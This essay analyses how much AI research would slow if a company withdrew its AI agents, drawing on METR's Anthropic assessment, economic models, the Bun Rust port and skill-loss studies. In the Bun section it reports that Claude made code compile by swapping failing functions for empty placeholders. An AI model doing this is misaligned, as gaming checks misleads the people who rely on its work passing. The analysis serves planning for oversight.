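If f stayed at 55 percent, the rise in individual uplift from 6 to 12 would have raised u only from 1.83 to 2, and even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2.2. A company in this position speeds up mainly by giving AI more kinds of work. The formula also implies that losing AI would feel worse to individuals than it would be for the company. An engineer might find that a day's coding now takes twelve days, while the whole project takes twice as long.

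The self-reports may be too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Some of the extra work probably also has little value, as Redwood Research argued about code in its post.

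### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside estimate of the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

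METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

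The table applies the simple rule to this range. The last column assumes that 80 percent of the extra pace would be lost without the AI.

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace left if AI caused all the acceleration | Pace left if AI caused 80 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 77% | 82% |
| 2 times | 50% | 60% |
| 3 times | 33% | 47% |

These percentages are probably too high for a team using no AI at all, because staff in METR's baseline period already used chatbots and, towards the end, coding agents.

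They also describe how fast models improve, which is different from how fast research goes. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and companies could keep adding chips after switching off their agents. Suppose the old pace was 1, with chips and research each contributing half, as Lermen's growth rates roughly imply. If the pace has since doubled to 2 and chips still contribute 0.5, research now contributes 1.5. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 on METR's 80 percent guess, with research contributing 0.7. Models would improve at 60 percent of the present pace, but research would run at only 47 percent of its present rate.

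METR's 80 percent figure also applies to a company that never had the extra help. A company that had just lost that help would be worse off, because its staff would have to spend time learning systems that agents had built.

Outsiders have found it hard to test the twofold figure. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate. The steeper trend becomes clear only with the unreleased models, whose scores outsiders cannot check.

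Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

However, METR does not seem to have been looking for this result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The twofold estimate is uncertain, but it is better evidence about the whole process than engineers' estimates of their own productivity, however many there are.

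METR's figure also applies only to well-specified tasks. If AI speeds up these tasks more than vaguely specified ones, losing it would slow progress on benchmarks more than it would slow much of safety research.

### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September the company did not claim to have reached it. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

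According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic later said in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, filed on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based the new determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it doesn't necessarily mean that the pace doubled in a few weeks. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the system card is about a single model and the determination is about where the research is going.

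So the filing is better evidence about the future, when Anthropic expects to depend more on AI, than about the present. It does not show that switching off AI today would halve the company's pace. But a fallback that was adequate in November 2026 might no longer be enough a year later.

METR suspects that the change came earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

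Anthropic has commercial reasons to expect a high u. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. But a company must also warn investors of risks in its prospectus, which is a reason to announce a threshold early. Anthropic's McCandlish was more cautious in his response to METR, writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

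### Labour and chips

Even an exact value of u would not settle what withdrawal would leave, because research needs chips as well as labour. A researcher without chips cannot test an idea, and chips without researchers have nothing to run. Economists call such inputs complements. A simple model of them is

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

where Y is the pace of research, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, from people and AI together. Let all three start at 1. If agents raise L to 10 and K stays the same, Y rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Switching the agents off brings it back to 1, which is 55 percent of the AI-run pace. Adding even more labour would not have helped much, since Y can never reach 2 while K stays at 1.

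Now suppose the company has also bought ten times as many chips. With agents, K, L and Y are all 10. If the agents are removed, L falls to 1 and Y falls to 1.8. Research then runs at 18 percent of its pace with agents, but still 1.8 times as fast as before the company had agents, because each person now has ten times the computing power.

The numbers in this model are illustrative. The most important assumption is how easily labour and chips can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In the general formula Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The formula above uses ρ = −1, so its elasticity is 0.5. The table shows the share of the pace that remains when labour falls from 10 to 1, for different elasticities and growth in chips.

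| Elasticity of substitution | Chips unchanged | Chips doubled | Chips up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 (the formula above) | 55% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 18% | 25% | 55% |

If a company has the same number of chips as before, it loses least when labour and chips cannot replace each other, because the extra labour was mostly wasted. If it has ten times as many chips, it loses most in that case, because it cannot use the new chips without the extra labour.

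Estimates of how fast computing capacity and staff have grown help to choose between the columns. At a doubling every seven months, the world's AI computing capacity would have grown about eightfold since February 2025, when Claude still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading companies also grew, by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. If both trends continued, chips per employee have grown by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 since February 2025.

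The middle column is therefore probably closest to the truth. The elasticity also matters least there, with between 25 and 50 percent of the pace remaining after withdrawing AI. This is lower than METR's figures suggest, mainly because the model assumes that AI multiplies labour by ten. If AI only doubled labour, the formula with doubled chips would give 67 percent.

The result also depends on the weights. The formula starts by weighting labour and chips equally, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had a weight of one third and chips two thirds, withdrawing AI after chips had doubled would leave research at 55 percent of its speed instead of 40 percent.

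Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to measure how well each could replace the other in AI research. They also contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes those findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that AI companies do not publish the data needed for the estimate, such as how many of their staff do research and how much of their computing is used for different kinds of experiment. No published elasticity is yet reliable enough for choosing a row of the table.

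### What researchers say about the chip bottleneck

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee, multiplying labour by 900 while chips grew at their usual rate. The interviewees estimated that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

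With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a speedup of 1.998 for a 900-fold increase in labour, almost exactly the low end of their range of 2 to 20. An elasticity of 1 gives 30, above the high end. Their estimates therefore suggest that labour and chips are complements, but not how strongly. A company that reached this stage and then lost its AI would keep 5 to 50 percent of its research pace.

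Most of the five thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not speed it up enormously. Others expected AI to get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. They disagreed about how much this would help. One thought human researchers were already good at picking experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can be.

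Their distinction between small and large experiments matters especially for a human-only team. Small experiments usually require mainly time to write the code, so agents help a great deal. Agents help less with large experiments, which require mainly chips, and researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at a smaller scale first. If AI were withdrawn, a team would have to cut back most on small experiments, though it could partly make up for this with non-AI software that tries many settings automatically.

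A team could not replace all its small experiments with a few large ones, because small tests filter out bad ideas before anyone uses much computing power on them. But small tests don't always predict what happens at full size. One interviewee said that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Forethought contacted the five through its own professional networks, and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. They were also predicting the effects of labour that no company had. METR, by contrast, studied a company that was already using agents heavily, and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more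 detailed information. The two findings are compatible if a limited supply of chips slows AI research without yet ending the acceleration.

### Three imaginary companies

A 2025 thought experiment about a much larger change in labour compares three companies that use the same total amount of computing power over very different lengths of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
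| Time to think and work | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All match the best people |
| H100 chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into a calendar year. The people who proposed the thought experiment guess that SlowCorp would make at most about a tenth as much progress as NormalCorp. They then argue that AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp should be at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, and estimate it at about 20 times.

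They reason that nothing makes today's companies a natural turning point. They imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people and whose researchers are no better than our median. NormalCorp would seem as astonishing to the aliens as an automated company does to us. Anyone who expects extra labour to stop helping just above the human level would have to explain why it did not stop helping just above the aliens' level.

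The experiment was meant to show how much full automation might speed up research, but it can also be used to estimate how much research would slow down without AI. If AutomatedCorp lost its AI researchers, it would become NormalCorp and keep about 5 percent of its pace on the best estimate of the speedup, or 10 percent on the lower estimate. These figures are much too pessimistic for 2026, because no company has anything like AutomatedCorp's workforce. They do suggest that the loss from withdrawing AI could grow from about half the pace of research to nearly all of it if companies automate the rest of their research.

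A critic objected that SlowCorp would do badly mainly because nobody knows how to use 625,000 chips per researcher, rather than because it is short of labour. AI companies have developed their methods around a far lower number. Computing power in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but gradually enough for researchers to adapt. A SlowCorp that had always had too many chips and too few people would have put much more effort into automating routine experiments and training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less.

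The critic wanted to show that the comparison exaggerates the gains from automation, but the same objection implies that the labour and chips model underestimates the initial loss from withdrawing AI. A company that suddenly switched off its agents would be unprepared, with chips, software and schedules all suited to a workforce it no longer had. It would then recover as its staff changed their methods. Nobody knows how long that would take, but a company that had already run some projects without agents would presumably adapt sooner.

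The human-only team would have one important advantage over SlowCorp, which is more calendar time. A three-month training run cannot fit into SlowCorp's week, but it would still take the human-only team three months. The people watching the run would also have more time to think between results than they had when working at the agents' pace.

The thought experiment also combines parallel labour with serial speed, which differ in value. Many workers in parallel get in one another's way and may keep rediscovering the same few ideas. A harsh version of the penalty that economists sometimes use for this raises the number of workers to the power of 0.4. On that assumption, 50 times as many workers increase speed only about fivefold (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8). Companies whose agents mostly add parallel labour would then lose much less if the agents were withdrawn than their number suggests, but losing serial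 speed would be far more serious.

### Why the old pace might not come back

The 1/u rule assumes that people who lose AI return to their former rate of progress, but the problems they work on will have changed. In many industries, research becomes harder as technology improves, so companies need ever more effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. They cite a 2024 estimate that pretraining efficiency improved about threefold a year. The estimate predates coding agents, so people achieved that rate largely by hand. This is encouraging for a slow programme, because a human-only team that matched the rate would need only a third as much computing power after a year to train an equally capable model.

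To keep improving efficiency, companies increased their staff and chips at roughly the same rate as efficiency grew. If that relationship holds, research effort has to grow in proportion to efficiency for efficiency to keep improving at the same rate. Suppose AI agents have made two years of progress in one, so that efficiency is three times higher than it would have been. A human-only team starting from there would need about three times the effort to restore the old rate, though some of that could come from the chips the company has bought since.

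The team still benefits from the agents' discoveries, and only its rate of further improvement suffers.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the uplift will feed on itself, as Lermen expects. They call this feedback loop a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even without more people or chips. The condition is that the product of three terms exceeds 1:

- the return to research, or how much efficiency grows for each increase in research effort;
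- how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort;
- how much each gain in efficiency adds to AI capability.

By their calibration, the product passes 1 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate the increase at 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet strong enough to reach that threshold, though they believe it is getting stronger. Compounded over 20 points, a 9 percent increase per point multiplies productivity by 5.6, while a 15 percent increase multiplies it by about 16.

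The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it may be too high for the whole research process. It doesn't contradict METR's finding that progress has doubled. Research can accelerate for years because companies keep adding people, chips and better AI, even if AI alone would not make it accelerate.

Below the threshold, a company that stopped expanding would eventually slow down even with its agents. The gap between the company and a human-only team might be large, but AI alone would not make that gap grow ever faster. Above the threshold, u would rise with each generation of models, and the company would lose more by withdrawing its agents with every month it waited. A company that thinks it may need to withdraw its agents therefore has a reason to practise working without them before it reaches the threshold.

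### Picking the low apples

In another model, agents' research is like picking apples. Each new generation of agents quickly collects the gains within its reach, then stalls because the rest are too high. At that point, adding agents helps very little. One agent may be worth a week of a person's work, but two are worth less than two weeks. A company does best by spending on agents first and then returning to people, until stronger agents or a human discovery put more gains within reach.

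In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, set an agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. In about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the code himself, but most were adjustments to existing settings, and he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

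In a public contest to train a model of the same size as quickly as possible, entrants have set 77 successive records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the improvements made with AI's help saved about 1 percent each, while Muon, a training method that people devised in October 2024, saved 21 percent on its own. Other AI developers have since adopted Muon.

If the model is right, withdrawing the agents would slow research less than u implies if they had just finished finding the easy gains. The company would keep those gains, and people would have had to find the next ones anyway. Withdrawal would slow research more just after the release of a new model, when many easy gains remain. Measuring u during such a spurt would also overstate what the agents add over a whole year.

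However, the contest results are already old for this field, and stronger models can find harder improvements. The apple-picking model also describes agents that work on their own, whereas Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Without AI, an engineer who now uses an agent to test a difficult idea in an afternoon would lose that help even if no easy gains remained. METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

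Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, especially those where results are easy to verify. This could produce growth spurts that end when the parts AI helps less with limit overall progress. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, if the code that runs on the chips already achieves 50 percent of its possible efficiency, that efficiency can at most double.

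A company could learn more by taking AI agents away from randomly chosen research projects and comparing their progress with that of the other projects. The trial would have to last several months and span at least one model release. A shorter trial would mostly measure how badly researchers cope in their first few weeks without agents, or how many easy problems happened to be left.

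## Could people take over work that AI has built?

A trial like that would also test whether people can pick up a project where the agents left it, which is an assumption behind the estimates of pace. If they can't, staff on the slow programme will have to spend months reading first or go back to older work. They may not understand the code they inherit, and may have lost some of the skill they need to work on it alone. They also have to decide what to try next, though people are probably still better at this than the agents.

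### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. The following May, Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

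Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once while Sumner supervised. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI usage at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and hardly anyone noticed the change, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

Nobody could have read all the code in that time. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Assuming a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, one minute of that output would take more than four hours to read. The million or so lines that Sumner eventually merged would take one person about 84 working weeks.

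Sumner watched the process and read some of the output. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed Claude's instructions and left the code to Claude. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

Sumner wanted his team to be able to maintain the result. Four features of the project would also help a team that had no AI at all:

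- The new code follows the old. Claude translated 1,448 files largely one by one and kept Bun's architecture, so an engineer who knows where something was in the Zig version has a good chance of finding it in the Rust one.
- The tests work for both versions. Bun's test suite makes about 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux alone, and it does not depend on the language Bun is written in.
- The main decisions are on paper. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. A second document records how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
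- Ordinary software does some of the checking. The Rust compiler rejects many of the memory bugs that troubled the Zig version, and a human-only team would still have its compiler.

The compiler may even make some of this code easier for people to maintain than the code they wrote themselves. They would still have to check that apparent successes were real. At one stage, Claude got the program to compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were really running.

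Bun is about as favourable a case as possible, because the new version only had to do what the old one did and Sumner could always compare the two. Research code is supposed to do something new, so if agents invent a training method, there is no older version to copy and no test suite that defines success.

A company could create some of Bun's advantages on purpose. For code that runs on the chips or loads data, it could keep a slow, simple version written by people, and check that the agents' fast version gives the same numbers on small inputs. This would not help with a new training method, because nobody knows in advance what numbers it should give.

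The advantages also fade. Sumner planned to make the code more like ordinary Rust after the next release, and each such change makes an engineer's knowledge of the Zig version less useful. The Bun engineers work at Anthropic and have Claude to help them, so their success in maintaining the port so far is weak evidence of how well they could maintain it without AI.

### Going back to code that people understand

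A team that can't understand the work it takes over from AI could restart from the last version it did understand. Bun's team would lose fairly little by doing this. It could go back to the Zig version, without whatever it had added since and with its old memory bugs.

Sumner estimates that redoing the port by hand would take three engineer-years, and he says the team could not have fixed bugs or security problems in the meantime. Such estimates also tend to be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. A similar overrun would turn three engineer-years into eight.

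An AI company would lose much more. Suppose Anthropic went back to its code from February 2025, before Claude wrote much of it. Suppose its models improved at the old pace until October 2025 and then twice as fast for the 13 months since, in line with METR's assessment. At the old pace, that progress would take 8 + (2 × 13) = 34 months to repeat, so a human-only team working at that pace would need nearly three years to get back to where the company is now. If the staff still understood the code from October 2025, they would need 26 months.

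These figures are rough. The team would keep the company's chips and could avoid repeating most of the agents' failures, but it would lack the chatbots that contributed to the old pace.

A partial restart seems more sensible. The company might keep the agents' code where a simple comparison can reveal errors, and have people rewrite the code that determines whether a model has passed its safety tests.

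A team that went back to old code would still have data shaped by AI. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "data debris" for the labels and classifications that a withdrawn AI system leaves in an organisation's records, where staff continue to treat them as accurate. At an AI company, this could include training text that agents filtered or test answers that agents graded. A team that trained a new model on such data would still be relying on the agents' judgement, even if people had written all the code.

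### What people learn while AI does the work

Restarting or repairing code takes skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best experiment on how AI affects programmers' skill. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

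The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. The averages were 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without (InfoQ, 2026). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), which is large for an experiment on learning. But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to about 7. The AI group finished around two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

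The largest gap was in debugging. This is a problem for a human-only team, because much of its work after AI was withdrawn would be finding faults in unfamiliar code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to practice, because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

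| How people used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
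| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Participants who kept thinking while using AI did about as well as the group without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic also stresses that the stronger participants used AI to build understanding. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with.

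Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, since people who use agents don't have to think as much about what to ask. They did not test this.

The experiment that Bastani and colleagues ran in high-school mathematics, which Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, supports the same conclusion. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it but, after losing it, scored below classmates who had never used one.

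### From novices to senior researchers

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones. A student learning algebra is still forming a skill, whereas a scientist who has trained models for ten years already has one and may or may not be losing it. The paper also warns that the evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled experiments are small and data from real workplaces mostly show people using skills they already have.

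The students' results are therefore some evidence about who will be able to audit AI research in ten years, but almost none about today's chief scientists. The programmers' results are more informative than Anthropic's description of them as mostly junior suggests. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

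These were often experienced people learning something new with AI, as senior staff also do when their company's software changes every month. An engineer who trained models by hand in 2023 may still remember how, but has probably learned the systems built since then with an agent's help and may understand those systems much less well than they think. If so, a human-only team would be better at restarting from old code than at taking over the latest version, even though its managers would want it to do the latter.

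The best evidence on the loss of existing skill comes from medicine. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After they had used AI routinely, the rate at which they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without its help fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. This suggests that experience does not fully protect against losing a skill, though the study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. Spotting a growth is also a quick visual skill, and the ability to design experiments may fade more slowly.

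Frimpong calls such losses "capability debris". Frimpong argues that an organisation that removes an AI system may find that it has too few skilled staff, that nobody remembers the unwritten parts of the job, and that the remaining staff no longer trust their own judgement. Managers often assume instead that the old abilities will come back by themselves.

This is plausible, but Frimpong does not test it and argues mainly from older research on automation. One of the paper's two cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is about other kinds of damage. The other, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, is included partly to make capability debris plausible, but Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected the recruiters' judgement. The endoscopists are better evidence for capability debris than either case.

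None of this work measures how quickly skill returns with practice. The sceptics' argument depends on that recovery taking longer than a company can delay withdrawing AI. If an engineer who is rusty in November is competent again by January, a company could plan for it.

### Why companies let reserve skill run down

A company could prevent much of this by keeping its people in practice, but that costs output now. Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice. A firm has AI that produces output α when it works and fails with probability π. When the AI fails, a worker does the job alone and produces s, which is less than α. The firm chooses h, the share of the work that it routes through the worker, from 0 to 1. Since the worker is worse than the AI, a higher h lowers output today, but it also changes the worker's skill in the next period:

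s′ = s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s)

Here φ is how fast people learn when they are involved, and γ is how fast they lose skill when they leave the work to AI. Skill stays level when the term in square brackets is zero, which happens at

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

In two of their illustrations, Singh and colleagues set φ to 0.5 and γ to 0.3. With those values, the worker has to be involved in 57 percent of the work to stay in practice if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. The more reliable the AI is, the more of its work people have to share to be ready for its failures, until the firm might as well not have the AI.

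This result assumes that people learn only when the AI fails and they have to step in. The model doesn't cover a small group that practices by doing whole projects without agents. Such a group therefore looks like a better way to keep skills in reserve than having everyone partly involved in the agents' work.

The firm also has less incentive to train workers as it comes to expect fewer AI failures. If workers can't leave, the firm trains them only to the level it needs from a fallback. The AI's performance when it works doesn't affect this decision, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI is down. The firm trains its least skilled workers first because they are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level.

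Workers who can change employers take their skills with them, so a rival can hire people whom another firm paid to train. When workers care little about learning on the job, firms invest no more in skill than a firm whose staff couldn't leave, and usually less. When workers care a lot about it, firms may compete for them by offering jobs that build skill, and then tend to favour the workers closest to the AI's skill level.

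In one example, one of two identical firms ends up keeping its workers fully involved, while the other does not involve them at all. Workers later move between the two, and the firm that invested nothing in training earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6 percent more than the 7.465 earned by the firm that trained them. The numbers are only illustrative, and the AI in this example fails far more often than a company would tolerate, 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later.

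As in the model, researchers at AI companies can change employers. But the model also assumes that every firm pays the same wage for the same skill, whereas AI companies can compete on pay. Singh and colleagues report that their main results still hold in a numerical study that lets firms pay bonuses.

A bigger problem is that failures in the model are occasional and independent of what the firm knows about its AI. A company that stops trusting its agents could need all of its people at once, and for months. In the model, anyone at least as good as the AI also keeps their skill without practice. The model therefore can't show whether senior researchers will lose their judgement, only that firms have weak reasons to maintain skills at which the AI is already better.

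Companies outside AI have tried some remedies. Singh and colleagues mention requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they get access to AI, and to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it. An AI laboratory could copy these rules with little loss of output. Singh and colleagues also mention settings where nobody may use AI. These would reduce a laboratory's output more, but would come much closer to practice for a withdrawal of AI.

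### Deciding what to try next

Judgement about research may be the scarcest of these skills, and it is the one people have handed over least. A team led by researchers at Princeton tested agents' judgement with "shadow evaluations", giving them questions whose answers people had already found but not yet published. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes these evaluations, which Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026.

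The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to answer the questions and write their own papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs stopped with more than half of the budget for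 model use unspent.

A person who took over either project would have had working code and a finished draft, but would have needed to revisit the first day's decisions. That is much better than starting from nothing. It also fits OpenAI's September figures, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, while the agents had six days, so the comparison favours people. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and says it recruited collaborators who don't share that view. Team members still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had ideas and got stuck.

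METR has found a similar pattern in a narrower task, the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It compares people and agents by what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake agents in the amount of progress made. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1 percent increase in training speed.

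The best agents had horizons of up to $3,000. At that budget, a person could make the program about 1.2 percent faster in 20 hours of work. A team that lost agents that work alone would therefore need about half a week of one person's time to replace them on this problem. The actual loss would be larger, because METR did not measure people working with agents, and most of the benefit may come from that. METR's estimate of the cost of human labour is also very uncertain.

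In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer one reason people might keep this advantage. Language models learn from published work, which leaves out most failed experiments and much of what experienced scientists know but never write down. They make this argument about the natural sciences, where checking an idea can take months in a laboratory, and accept that AI has an easier time in fields with quick, reliable checks.

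In AI research, the records may even contain knowledge that people lack. Agents now carry out many of the experiments, and their logs record both failures and successes. Five years ago, a researcher who had watched a method fail would remember it, but now the failure may be recorded only in a log that nobody has opened. A human-only team would keep its general sense of what makes a good experiment, but it might repeat many recent mistakes unless someone had already written a readable summary of them.

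People may not keep this advantage for long. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a measured limit is evidence about one model on one date. In METR's contest runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found only improvements that disappeared when METR checked them, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real ones. Anthropic has released stronger models since the shadow evaluations, which the team plans to repeat regularly. If agents start to pass the evaluations, people could still take over the work, but they would probably be worse than the agents at every stage, including choosing what to do.

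### People who have had to work without AI

The most direct evidence would come from taking AI away from people who rely on it, but this has become hard to arrange. In 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR found that AI slowed expert programmers down on longer tasks. If that result was typical, a company could have withdrawn its AI coding tools that year and lost very little.

By 2026, METR considered it very difficult to measure accurately how much faster researchers work with AI, partly because Becker and colleagues had trouble finding developers who were willing to work without it. This reluctance doesn't show that developers can't work without AI, but it does bias the experiments. The developers who agree to take part are probably those who would lose least, so estimates based on them will make giving up AI look easier than it is.

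Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants did data-science tasks with AI. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their extra ability when they lost access to it. The consultants had never had the skill themselves, so they resemble a manager who directs coding agents more than an engineer who used to write code.

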